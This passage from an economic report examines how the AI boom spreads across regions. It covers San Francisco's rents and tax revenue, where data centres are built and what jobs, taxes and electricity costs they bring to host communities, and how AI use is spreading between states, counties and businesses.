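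This money spreads well beyond the Bay Area. About 40% of the state's general budget goes to schools and community colleges, and much of the rest pays for health care and other services across California. San Francisco has about 2% of the state's residents, so if the state spent the same amount on each resident, about 98 cents of each dollar would go elsewhere in California. A San Francisco company's stock listing can therefore help fund schools in Fresno, but it can help schools in Ohio only through federal taxes.

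Tax revenue from capital gains and share options is unreliable. California's fell by about two-thirds after the dot-com crash. In November 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's budget adviser, linked a surge in income-tax receipts to investors' enthusiasm for AI and warned that share prices might be too high. Even with the surge, it forecast a state deficit of about $18 billion.

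### Who loses inside the metro

The 17% rise in house prices added about $255,000 to the value of a $1.5 million house, whether or not its owner worked in AI. Tenants, who make up close to two-thirds of the city's residents according to Mission Local (May 2026), gained nothing from the rise. More than a third of households already spent over 30% of their income on rent.

The increase most affects tenants who have to move, such as a couple expecting a child or a tenant whose landlord evicts them. They face the asking rents for vacant apartments, while the city's rent control limits increases for existing tenants in most older buildings. Across the metro, average asking rents rose by more than $1,000 a month in a year, to $4,600, according to Zillow data that Hong cites. A household renting at that average would pay over $12,000 a year more than if it had moved a year earlier.

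Rising rents affect even well-paid technology workers. Hong interviewed a software engineer at Meta who earns almost $200,000 a year and shares an apartment in San Mateo County, south of the city. His landlord raised the rent by 9.9%, and he stayed because San Francisco would have cost more.

In September Lurie declared an emergency for renters, according to Gilman (2026, *Lurie declares ‘rent emergency’ as S.F. rents spike due to AI boom*), and city leaders began work on a plan to protect tenants. Months earlier, the controller's office had called rising rents a bright spot because developers build more when they can charge more. Both views can be right, but new apartments take years to finish and tenants pay the higher rents now. Alvarado (2026), in *SF's AI Housing Crisis Is Breaking The Rules of Econ 101*, reports that some people in the city doubt that a lack of housing fully explains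 the rising rents and evictions.

Outside AI, some technology workers lost their jobs as older companies shrank, and other workers now compete for housing with people whose shares are worth millions. KQED's *Real Estate, Climate and Wild Parties?* (2026) notes that local prices, from coffee to apartments, tend to follow what technology workers can pay. A hotel receptionist may have a job because of the recovery and still end up poorer if she has to move and her rent rises by more than her pay.

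## Where data centres are built and what their hosts receive

San Francisco's AI developers spend much of their money on data centres in other regions. A data centre needs few staff and no customers nearby, so its owner can consider sites across the country, including regions with no AI developers.

### What decides a site

*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) reviews research on site choice and ranks power supply and grid capacity as the most important factors, because a large AI site often needs hundreds of megawatts within a short time. (A large nuclear reactor produces about a thousand megawatts, or one gigawatt.) Cheap power is little use if the utility needs years to connect the site. Some developers avoid the wait by building their own power plants. E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* cites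 an estimate from the research firm Cleanview that a third of planned data centres would do this, mostly with gas.

Developers value access to fibre-optic cables almost as much as access to power. They also look for cheap land, quick permits, a cool climate and a low risk of floods or earthquakes. They consider water for cooling too, but Ma notes that good access to power often outweighs a shortage of water.

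Researchers disagree about how much tax breaks influence where data centres are built. Virginia has exempted large data centres from sales tax on their equipment since 2010, and about 90% of the industry there uses the exemption, according to WHRO (2024). In 2019 the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which evaluates state programmes for Virginia's legislature, estimated that 90% of the investment receiving the exemption would otherwise have gone to other states. But Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, finds that state incentives equal only about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale sites, which large technology companies build for their own use. It concludes that power, land and fibre determine where these sites are built. Both findings could be right, since a company choosing between two states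 with equally good power may still pick the one that saves it 2%.

Training an AI model can take place far from any user, because it runs on thousands of chips for weeks or months and nobody is waiting for a reply. Many services can also run at a distance. Light travels through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal takes about 25 milliseconds to go from New York to Abilene, Texas, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, and back. A chatbot usually needs several hundred milliseconds to start answering, so the user won't notice the added delay.

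Other services have to be closer. A bank that keeps identical copies of its records in two buildings may need the copies to agree within a millisecond or two, so the buildings can be at most about 100 kilometres apart. Financial trading and some online games also need very fast responses. These uses keep ordinary cloud computing near large metros and existing data centres, while AI training can be done wherever power is available.

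### Where the capacity is

Data centres used 4.7% of American electricity in 2024 and could use 11.8% by 2030, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). Northern Virginia is the world's largest market, with about 13% of reported global capacity when JLARC studied the industry in 2024. Virginia has 575 of the country's 3,995 data centres and Texas has 410, according to The Energy Mag's *Mapping Out America's AI Data Center Boom* (2026). Other established markets include Hillsboro, Oregon (1,600 megawatts); Phoenix (1,560); Columbus, Ohio (1,170); and Atlanta (1,070), according to Henrico Citizen, citing JLARC.

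The largest AI sites are distributed differently. Epoch AI tracks 99 of them worldwide, with 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. The table combines that dataset with Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Largest in late 2026 | Megawatts | Largest when complete | Megawatts |
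|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, Tennessee | 1,246 | Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | 2,263 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,925 |
| Abilene, Texas | 824 | Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1,750 |
| New Albany, Ohio | 676 | Richland Parish, Louisiana | 1,632 |
| Atlanta area, Georgia | 636 | Memphis, Tennessee | 1,531 |

The figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It reports that its data covered about 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026.

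Some host communities are very small, such as Richland Parish, where Meta is building its Hyperion site and about 20,000 people live. None of the five largest planned sites is in Virginia or Texas, so the biggest new projects are moving away from the established hubs.

But the older data-centre hubs are still growing. *Powering Intelligence*, a report by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues for the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), projects data-centre capacity by state. Virginia is the only state where data centres use more than 20% of electricity today. In EPRI's middle scenario, seven others pass that level by 2030: Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming. Over the same period, Virginia's share rises to between 39% and 57%. The projections include cryptocurrency mining and depend on how many announced projects developers finish.

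Capacity is therefore becoming less concentrated among states, but it still reaches few communities. Only 7.6% of American counties had hosted a data centre by 2020, up from 3.0% in 2005 (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, 2026). A single AI site can now be larger than the whole Atlanta market was in 2024, so billions of dollars can go to one rural county and nothing to its neighbours.

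In other countries too, data centres tend to cluster near a leading city until power or land runs short. Ireland's data centres, mostly around Dublin, used about a fifth of the country's metered electricity in 2023. When Singapore stopped approving new sites in 2019, developers turned to the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor, where Epoch AI now tracks at least two large AI sites. China is harder to map. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version of Epoch AI's data were Chinese, because open sources reveal little about other sites there.

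### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

JLARC's December 2024 study, which predates the largest AI projects, estimated that data centres supported 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia, mostly during construction, and $5.5 billion in labour income, according to NAIOP's *Virginia Releases Data Center Impact Study* (2024). The industry invested $24 billion in the state in fiscal 2023, according to the Data Center Coalition, an industry group. That is about 3,100 jobs per billion dollars invested, including jobs at suppliers and at the shops where workers spend their pay. JLARC found that a typical building had about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction and around 50 after it opened.

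Estimates for single projects show how much depends on what is counted.

| Project | Construction jobs per $1 billion | Permanent jobs per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2024 plan for Richland Parish, on-site jobs | 500 at the peak | 50 |
| Proposal for a former paper mill in Jay, Maine | No figure | 230 to 270 |
| Forecast for a 100-megawatt AI site in Brazil, including suppliers | About 2,500 | About 370 |

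Meta announced $10 billion of investment, 5,000 construction workers at the peak and 500 permanent jobs. A year later, its financing deal put the cost of the site at $27 billion. If it still employs 500 people, that is fewer than 20 for each billion dollars. The Brazilian forecast comes from the consulting arm of the Getulio Vargas Foundation, and a data-centre company and a gas company paid for it, as *Data Centers* (2026) notes. (The table assumes five reais to the dollar.)

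Such forecasts usually rely on input-output models, which use records of what industries buy from each other to trace spending through a local economy. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) describes the usual calculation, which adds direct jobs at the site, indirect jobs at suppliers and induced jobs that come from workers' spending. The economist Michael Hicks objects in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that these models count every opening at a data centre as a new job for the region. But an electrician who takes one may leave another local employer short of staff.

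### What happened to jobs, pay and house prices

Three research teams have tried to measure the effect from what happened in American counties. They used different comparisons and reached very different results.

| Study | Comparison | Jobs | Wages | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Zeng | Similar counties without data centres | +3.5% | +5% | No figure |
| Alvarez and colleagues, first version | Counties with different historical advantages for data centres | +3.9% | +5.9% in total | +17.7% |
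| Brookings | Places where developers cancelled a planned data centre | 100 to 200 jobs | No change | +2% to 5% |

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, followed counties before and after their first data centre opened. Employment was 0.9% higher in the first three years and 3.5% higher in the longer term. In metropolitan counties, employment rose by 4.1% and wages by 5.5%, while the effects on both were negligible in less populous counties. Metropolitan counties already have the contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers that a data centre needs, while rural counties have to bring them in.

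These gains look too large to come from the data centres alone. In a county with 100,000 jobs, 3.5% is 3,500 jobs. A data centre with 100 permanent staff would have to support 34 other jobs for each of its own, far above the highest multiplier estimated for technology jobs. Some counties attracted several data centres after the first, which explains part of the gap. Developers may also have chosen counties that were about to grow anyway.

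Alvarez and colleagues tried to avoid that problem by predicting where data centres would go from two older facts about each county: how close it was to long-distance fibre cables and how many urban, college-educated people it had in 1980. The figures in the table are for a 2.7-fold increase in data-centre revenue. When they instead compared counties that ever had a data centre with those that never did, they found that having one raised house prices by an extra 77% of their 1995 level, which is more than a building with 50 workers could plausibly cause. Cities with many graduates were already pulling ahead after 1980, and the estimate probably includes part of that growth.

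Comparing counties only with others in the same state reduced the estimated employment effect to 2.6%, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A later version of the paper replaced the measure based on graduates with one based on terrain and access points to the fibre network, and still found gains in employment, wages and house prices.

Bahar and Wright's Brookings study has the most convincing comparison. It compares places that received a data centre with places where a developer announced one and then cancelled it. Both groups had attracted a developer, so they probably had similar land, power and growth prospects. Employment in data processing rose by 56% over ten years, but from such a small base that a typical county gained only 100 to 200 jobs. The study had 52 cancelled projects, so the results are imprecise, and the two groups may still differ in whatever caused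 the cancellations.

Bahar and Wright had earlier found much larger effects, which they revised after enlarging their sample. Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact* still reports their earlier result that total employment rises by 4% to 5%. The same article quotes the mayor of De Soto, Kansas, a town of 7,000 people, who expects 150 to 200 jobs. Those jobs would matter in De Soto if local people get them, but they would hardly change a region's income.

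If wages stay the same while house prices rise by 2% to 5%, homeowners gain and tenants lose, as they did on a much larger scale in San Francisco.

### Why large factories brought more

Economists have better evidence about car plants and other large factories, which local governments have long competed for, than about data centres. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010) compares the counties that won 47 large American plants with the runners-up in the companies' searches. Five years after the plants opened, existing factories in the winning counties were about 12% more productive than those in the losing counties. The gain was larger for factories whose workers or technology were similar to the new plant's, and local wages rose too.

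A data centre does little to start this process. A car plant brings skilled workers and parts suppliers that other local firms can use. A data centre's most expensive equipment comes from chip companies that are usually far away, and its few technicians rarely move to local firms. Its customers connect remotely, so they have no reason to open an office nearby. In *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026), Bahar and Wright use their earlier estimates to attribute the new data-processing jobs to hiring by the operator rather than to other companies moving in.

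Expensive factories do not always bring many factory jobs either. In *Where the CHIPS Fall*, Wu and Liu examined Maricopa County, Arizona, where semiconductor companies have promised about $300 billion of investment. They found large employment gains, but few of the added jobs were in manufacturing, and hiring at new chip plants only offset cuts at existing ones. A place that hosts data centres could see a similar rise in employment during construction. To keep those jobs, it would need a steady supply of new projects, as Northern Virginia has had.

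### Tax revenue and tax exemptions

The most reliable benefit for a host is property tax. Loudoun County, Virginia, collected $733 million from data centres in 2024, about $1,700 per resident and a third of the county's property tax, according to *How do data centers benefit the state's economy?*, a handout that cites JLARC. In the fiscal 2027 budget, data centres account for 45% of all local taxes, according to *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a summary by Loudoun Coalition, a local civic group.

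Residents benefit through lower taxes and better services. Blue Ridge Leader reports that the county taxes data-centre equipment at $4.15 per $100 of value but is lowering its rate on vehicles to $2.94. The county is also paying for more of its roads and schools from current revenue instead of borrowing.

How much tax a county collects depends heavily on the rate it sets. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of computers, and the county values them at 50% of their price in the first year, 40% in the second, and so on down to 10% in the fifth. The table shows five years of tax at three rates.

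| Tax rate per $100 | County revenue over five years |
|---|---|
| $4.15, as in Loudoun | $62 million |
| $1.25, as in Prince William County in fiscal 2020 | $19 million |
| $4.15 with an 85% discount | $9 million |

Prince William, Loudoun's neighbour, attracted the industry with a low tax rate that would have collected less than a third as much as Loudoun's from the same computers. Its rate has since caught up. WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025) reports an increase from $3.70 to $4.15, which officials expected to raise $18 million. A county with many data centres can raise its rate because companies cannot easily move a finished building. A place that wants its first data centre has less bargaining power. Abilene agreed to waive 85% of the city's property tax on the Stargate site, so the last row uses that discount.

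Virginia exempts the computers from sales tax, which is 6% in Northern Virginia. For the same $1 billion of computers, the exemption costs $60 million, almost as much as Loudoun collects. Most of that $60 million would have gone to the state. If the company would have built in Virginia anyway, taxpayers across the state are in effect paying for Loudoun's gain. But if the exemption brought the company to Virginia, the state gave up nothing it would otherwise have had.

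Virginia's tax exemption for data centres has cost the state more as the industry has grown. The cost was $1 billion in fiscal 2024, according to JoJack (2025), in *JLARC*, and $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Brookings. Loudoun County was one of the richest in the United States before most of its data centres opened, so the state's largest tax gains went to a county that had less need of them than most.

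Poorer counties can benefit too. Louisa County, in rural central Virginia, cut its tax rate on vehicles and other personal property by 15%, from $2.43 to $2.07, according to Cville Right Now, and paid for $30 million of capital projects in cash. But depending on data-centre taxes is risky, because computers lose most of their taxable value within five years and revenue falls unless companies keep replacing them. The Loudoun Coalition expects Loudoun County's building boom to end and wants the county to slow its spending growth before then.

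### Do data centres raise household electricity bills?

A new data centre can lower or raise the price of electricity for other customers. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to maintain and delivers one million megawatt-hours a year, or $100 per megawatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours a year and the grid has room to spare, the cost falls to $80 per megawatt-hour. If the utility has to spend another $50 million a year on new lines and power plants to serve it, the cost rises to $120.

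Until recently, data centres more often lowered household electricity rates than raised them. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered household rates by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024. To isolate the effect of data centres, they used the length of the motorways planned for each state in 1947, which helps predict where data centres were built. But the prediction is weak, and states with many motorways may differ in other ways that affect power prices. Two of the three researchers work for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI).

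Virginia had the most data centres of any state, yet its electricity rates rose by about the national average between 2019 and 2024. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026) also finds that rates tended to fall in states where demand grew. US household rates rose by 33% between 2019 and 2025, but most of that was general inflation. Average rates for all customers rose by only 3% in real terms, according to Utility Dive (2026). Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues attribute recent increases to several causes, including gas prices, spending on power lines, storms and wildfires.

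In counties where a utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect, Yue and Zeng instead found that prices rose by about 5% after a data centre opened. They consider this their least certain result. In the first version of their paper, Alvarez and colleagues also found a small increase, but it disappeared when they compared counties within the same state. That comparison could miss a real effect, because one utility often charges the same rates in many counties.

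The clearest evidence of higher bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio. At auction, PJM pays power plants to be available in future years. The cost of one year's supply rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion, Brookings reports. PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

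That added $10.48, or 9%, to the wholesale price of a megawatt-hour in 2026, according to Utility Dive (2026). A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year, close to the American average, would pay about $105 more if its utility passed on the full amount.

Much of this cost comes from data centres that do not exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, planned data centres accounted for $6.2 billion of the $16.4 billion total, according to Utility Dive. If companies abandon some of those plans, households will have paid for power plants that nobody needed. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM in November 2026 to postpone its next auction until it removes data centres from the forecast.

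Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM more than the data centres for higher prices. They rebuilt PJM's planning model and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Data centres and PJM could both be responsible, because a badly designed auction would make prices rise more when demand grows.

The studies also cover different years. Watten and colleagues' data end in 2024, before most of the PJM increases reached customers, and they warn that a supply shortage could reverse their result. Data centres probably did not raise bills in most of the country before 2025, but they are raising them in PJM now. The pressure may last, since PJM expects data-centre demand to grow by as much as 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

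The electricity costs of data centres spread much further than the tax revenue. A family in New Jersey can pay more for electricity because of data centres in Loudoun County, but only Loudoun collects the property tax. Customers across the PJM grid also pay for new power lines. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimated that they will pay about $4.4 billion for lines approved in 2024 to serve data centres.

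### Water and noise

Other burdens, such as water use, fall mainly on the area around the site. Ma reports that a large data centre can use hundreds of thousands to millions of gallons of water a day for cooling, though some designs need far less. In 2024, JLARC judged water use in Virginia to be sustainable, but that may not hold in a dry place such as Phoenix. Alvarez and colleagues find, in the later version of their paper, that data centres cause a lasting rise in the amount of water public utilities withdraw.

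JLARC found that noise was harder to fix. Cooling equipment runs day and night, and companies increasingly build data centres near homes. Diesel generators also pollute the air, but operators rarely run them. In 2023 the generators' emissions of some pollutants were only 7% of what their permits allowed, according to Henrico Citizen. People protesting against data centres often cite these problems as well as power prices.

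### Steering data centres to poorer regions

China has made the largest attempt to direct data centres inland. In February 2022 the government approved the Eastern Data, Western Computing programme, with eight national hubs. Some are near Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and the rest are in inland provinces with cheap land and power, such as Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. The inland hubs were meant to take storage, AI training and other work that can tolerate a delay, while services that need quick responses stayed in the east.

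The programme got data centres built. By mid-2024 the hubs had about 1.95 million server racks, and officials said 63% were in use. But many local governments had built data centres before they had customers. Reuters reported in July 2025 that some Chinese data centres were running at only 20% to 30% of capacity, and that the government was planning a national network to sell the surplus.

There is little sign that the hubs have made inland residents richer. GDP per person in Guizhou was about three-fifths of the national average in both 2021 and 2024. That comparison is crude, because the province also had heavy debts and a weak property market, and three years is a short time. But it fits the American evidence that data centres create little work for people nearby.

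Britain began its AI Growth Zones in 2025. The government offers data-centre developers in the zones faster planning decisions and grid connections. It also plans to discount their electricity from 2027, by up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, where wind farms often produce more power than the lines to England can carry. Most of the zones are in areas that lost heavy industry, including north-east England, south Wales and Lanarkshire in Scotland, but the first was at Culham in Oxfordshire, one of the richest parts of the country.

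The government said that the north-east zone could attract up to £30 billion of investment and create 5,000 jobs, or about 170 for each billion pounds. These are forecasts, and it is too early to see any effect of the zones on local pay. British councils also have less to gain than Loudoun. They collect business rates on property, but these mostly exempt computers, the most valuable part of a data centre.

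## How fast AI use is spreading between regions

A business can use AI without having a data centre or an AI developer nearby, so adoption could bring gains to regions that receive little from either. The most detailed record of how use spreads over time is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports by the AI developer Anthropic on how people use its model, Claude. The series began comparing American states in September 2025.

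*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI) to adjust for population. The AUI is a place's share of Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population (people aged 15 to 64), so an AUI of 1 means the two shares are equal. In August 2025, California had 25.3% of American Claude use and about 12% of the country's working-age people, which gives an AUI of 2.13.

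### Claude use by state, August 2025 to February 2026

In August 2025 the AUI was 3.82 in Washington, D.C., 3.78 in Utah, 2.13 in California and 1.58 in New York. In the 13 lowest states it ranged from 0.21 to 0.42. Working-age people in D.C. therefore used Claude about 18 times as much as those in the lowest state. Someone who lives in Maryland and uses Claude at an office in D.C. adds to the city's use but not to its population, so commuting may inflate D.C.'s figure, but it doesn't explain Utah's.

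Anthropic (2026) reported that AI use became more even across states in the three months to November, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.37 to 0.32. At that rate, the coefficient would reach zero in less than two years. Anthropic also used a statistical model and projected that states would reach equal use per person in two to five years.

The convergence then slowed. Using data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) lengthened the projection to between five and nine years. The top five states' share of use, adjusted for population, had fallen from 30% in August to 24%. That was still well above the roughly 10% that five of 51 places (the states and Washington, D.C.) would have if everyone used Claude equally.

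### How the projection works

Anthropic's model relates each state's AUI to its value one quarter earlier:

ln(AUI now) = a + b × ln(AUI one quarter earlier)

The natural logarithm of 1 is 0, so a state with average use has a value of 0, and the logarithm measures each state's gap from the average. The constant a is close to zero, so b is the fraction of that gap that remains after three months. If b is 0.77, a state with an AUI of 2 falls to 1.71 in the first quarter, and the gap shrinks by the same proportion each quarter after that.

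Half of the gap closes in ln(0.5) / ln(b) quarters. The table applies this formula to Anthropic's two main estimates of b and to 0.99, the benchmark Anthropic chose to represent important 20th-century technologies.

| b | Basis | Half of the gap closes in | 90% of the gap closes in | AUI one year after it was 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | Simple comparison of August and November | 8 months | 2.2 years | 1.28 |
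| 0.89 | Corrected for sampling error | 18 months | 4.9 years | 1.54 |
| 0.99 | Earlier technologies | 17 years | 57 years | 1.95 |

With the first two values, closing 90% of the gap takes roughly the projected two to five years. "Equal" use is therefore only approximate. Utah would still use Claude 14% more than the average state after closing 90% of its gap.

The simple estimate of 0.77 probably makes convergence look too fast. Anthropic's figures come from a random sample of a million conversations worldwide, and a state as small as Wyoming probably supplied only about a hundred of them. Suppose two states both have a true AUI that stays at 0.5, but by chance the August sample puts one at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. The November sample is a new draw, so the same errors are unlikely to recur and both states will probably come out closer to 0.5. The lower state will then appear to have caught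 up and the higher one to have slowed down.

Anthropic corrected for this with an instrument, a variable that predicts August use but is unrelated to the sampling error. The instrument was workforce composition, measured by how closely a state's mix of occupations matches the tasks people bring to Claude. Anthropic first predicted each state's August AUI from this measure, then compared the November AUI with the prediction. A state's mix of occupations doesn't depend on which conversations were in the August sample, so the prediction leaves out the sampling error.

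The correction raises b from 0.77 to 0.89, which implies that about 13% of the variation between states in August was noise. But it also makes the estimate less precise, so 0.89 is statistically distinguishable from 1, which would mean no convergence, only by a lenient standard. When Anthropic weighted states by population, b was 0.86, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out 1. The further narrowing by February makes it more likely that the convergence is real, though half a year of data is a weak basis for projecting nine years ahead.

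The model also assumes that every state is moving toward an AUI of 1. If a state with many programmers will always use Claude more than a state with many farms, the gaps may shrink for a while but never close.

### What the Claude figures leave out

Appel and colleagues could map only conversations on Claude.ai, the product for individual users. The state figures therefore exclude use through the application programming interface (API), which lets businesses and software developers connect Claude to their own programs.

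The omission matters because software work has been moving from Claude.ai to the API. Anthropic reports that between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. When a programmer in California switches, the state's measured use falls, even if the programmer now uses Claude more. This drop can look like convergence, and the instrument cannot correct for it because the instrument depends on the same mix of occupations.

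The effect is probably small so far. If computing made up 60% of Claude.ai use in one state and 36% nationally, an 18% drop in computing use everywhere would lower that state's AUI by about 5%. By comparison, the five leading states' share of use fell by a fifth. The effect could grow as software work continues to move.

The data also cover only one company's product and compare states instead of metros. Computing accounts for about a third of Claude.ai conversations but only 4% of American jobs, so Claude's users are not typical of people who use AI. A state's average could rise because people in its largest metro use Claude more, even if use in its small towns doesn't change.

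Anthropic compares its first projection with the roughly 50 years that Kalyani and colleagues estimated for earlier technologies, and concludes that AI is spreading about ten times faster. With the newer projection of five to nine years, the figure is six to ten times. But the 50-year estimate is based on job postings, and an employer takes much longer to create a job around a technology than a person takes to open a chatbot account.

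Household technologies are a closer match for AI. Appel and colleagues note that electricity reached farm households over 30 years after it reached cities, and that the personal computer took 20 years to reach most American homes. The internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two, but these are national figures and give little information about the gaps between regions.

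### How many people use AI, by county and metro

Microsoft has a broader measure, which covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and its own Copilot. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of working-age people who actively use AI in each of 3,143 counties. The researchers use anonymised usage records, mostly from desktop and laptop computers, and locate users by their internet addresses. They then adjust for differences in access to computers, smartphones and broadband.

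In a county with few users, one household can change the result. The researchers therefore combine each county's own data with data from neighbouring counties, the statewide pattern, and the county's age mix and urban or rural status. The estimate for a county of a few hundred people comes almost entirely from this additional information, whereas Maricopa County, Arizona, which contains Phoenix, is estimated almost entirely from its own data. To test the model, the researchers removed each state in turn and predicted the results for its larger counties from national patterns. These predictions differed from the full estimates by an average of two percentage points. There is no independent count to check the predictions or the estimates against, so the map is better evidence on rural areas as a group than on any single rural county.

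In early 2026, 32.9% of working-age people in metropolitan counties used AI, compared with 21.8% in counties with small towns and 16.2% in the most rural ones. Microsoft's chief data scientist, Juan Lavista Ferres, said that a large gap remained after accounting for age and income (Lichtenberg, 2026, *America's new AI map shows something surprising*). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no systematic link between living in a city and the value a user places on AI, so if rural people are half as likely to use it, the consumer surplus per rural resident is about half as large.

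AI use is high well beyond the places that develop the technology. Washington has the highest rate of use among the 35 largest metros, even with its commuter suburbs included, and rates are also high in Dallas, Houston, Miami and Atlanta. Many of the lower-ranked metros are older industrial areas.

College towns have the highest rates of AI use. In Williamsburg, Virginia, about 73% of people use AI, and 36.2% of residents are between 18 and 24, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026). Such a rate is a poor guide to how much local businesses use AI, because much of the use is probably coursework.

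### Businesses give a different ranking

From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17% and 20% of businesses reported using AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The figures come from the bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million businesses.

The survey is hard to use for measuring growth over a longer period because its question changed in November 2025. Until then, the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. The new question covers any business function, including marketing and accounting, and the share jumped to about 20% (Garcia Luna, 2026, *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*). A state's figure could therefore have doubled that winter even if the number of firms using AI did not.

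Businesses in Washington, D.C., Arizona and Colorado reported the highest rates of AI use in the first half of 2026 (O'Bannon, 2026, *Washington, D.C., Arizona, and Colorado Lead in Reported Business AI Use*). This ranking, which Mental Floss also reports, differs sharply from the other two measures.

| Place | Claude use, August 2025 (AUI) | Working-age people using AI, early 2026 | Business use, 2026 |
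|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, D.C. | 3.82 | 40.6% | Among the top three |
| California | 2.13 | 34.1% | 13th |
| New York | 1.58 | 32.9% | 38th |
| Texas | 0.71 to 0.88 | 35.4% | Outside the top ten |

Texas is below average in Claude use, but in Microsoft's data it has a larger share of working-age people using AI than California does. The AUI counts conversations, so a programmer who uses Claude all day adds far more to it than someone who asks one question a week. Microsoft counts each of them as one user. This helps explain why the gap between the highest and lowest places was 18 to 1 for Claude but only about 2 to 1 in Microsoft's data, where West Virginia had the lowest share, at 20.8%. States therefore differ more in how much people use AI than in whether they use it at all.

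New York may rank low in business AI use because every firm counts equally, whether it is a corner shop or a global bank. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, find that 18% of American firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. A state with a few large firms that use AI and many small shops and restaurants that don't would rank low even if much of its workforce had access to AI.

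Rankings of metros also vary. The University of South Florida's *2026 E-Insights Report* (2026) lists San Francisco, Boston and Seattle among the metros with high business use, apparently from data up to 2024. By June 2026 Phoenix was in the top three, according to a local news item, Hoodline's *Valley Goes All In as Phoenix Cracks Top 3 for Business AI* (2026). Phoenix may have caught up with the technology hubs, or the wider question may have favoured metros where firms use AI mainly for office work.

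Surveys of workers and executives give much higher national figures. A Federal Reserve note (2026) compares the Census data with other surveys. According to TechInformed's account of the note, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. One reason for the difference is that employees often use chatbots without telling their employers. Bonney and colleagues confirm that workers can use AI at firms that have not adopted it. Business surveys may therefore miss some AI use in regions where most employers are small.

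### What predicts how much a region uses AI

A state's mix of occupations is the best single predictor of its Claude use. Anthropic finds that a state whose share of computer and mathematical workers is 1% higher has 0.36% more use per person, so a state with twice the share of another would have about 28% more. This share alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation between states. Appel and colleagues found that use is 1.8% higher for each 1% of additional GDP per person, but income differences explain less than half of the variation.

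People also use Claude for different things in different places. According to Anthropic's summary of its 2025 data, finance is an unusually common use in New York, and people in Hawaii ask for help with tourism at twice the national rate. People in Washington, D.C., ask unusually often for help editing documents and preparing job applications.

Overall AI use also varies with local industry. Misra and colleagues compared counties with similar age profiles, incomes and levels of urbanisation. AI use was more common where a larger share of jobs was in professional services, information, finance and health care, and less common where more were in manufacturing, farming, construction and mining. Garcia Luna reports a similar pattern among firms. Nearly 40% of businesses in information and professional services use AI, compared with about 12% in manufacturing and under 10% in farming, construction,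 transport, hotels and restaurants.

Differences in AI use between industries could keep regional adoption rates apart even if firms in the same industry behaved identically everywhere. Suppose that 40% of professional and information firms use AI and 15% of all other firms do. A region with 30% of its firms in the first group would have an adoption rate of 22.5%, and a region with 10% would have a rate of 17.5%. The gap would close only if the other industries caught up or the second region attracted more professional and information firms.

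Larger firms are also more likely to use AI. In the Census Bureau's special AI survey, 30% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 17% of those with fewer than 20. Bonney and colleagues put the rate at 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Large firms have more repetitive work to automate, such as processing thousands of invoices, and more money for software and training.

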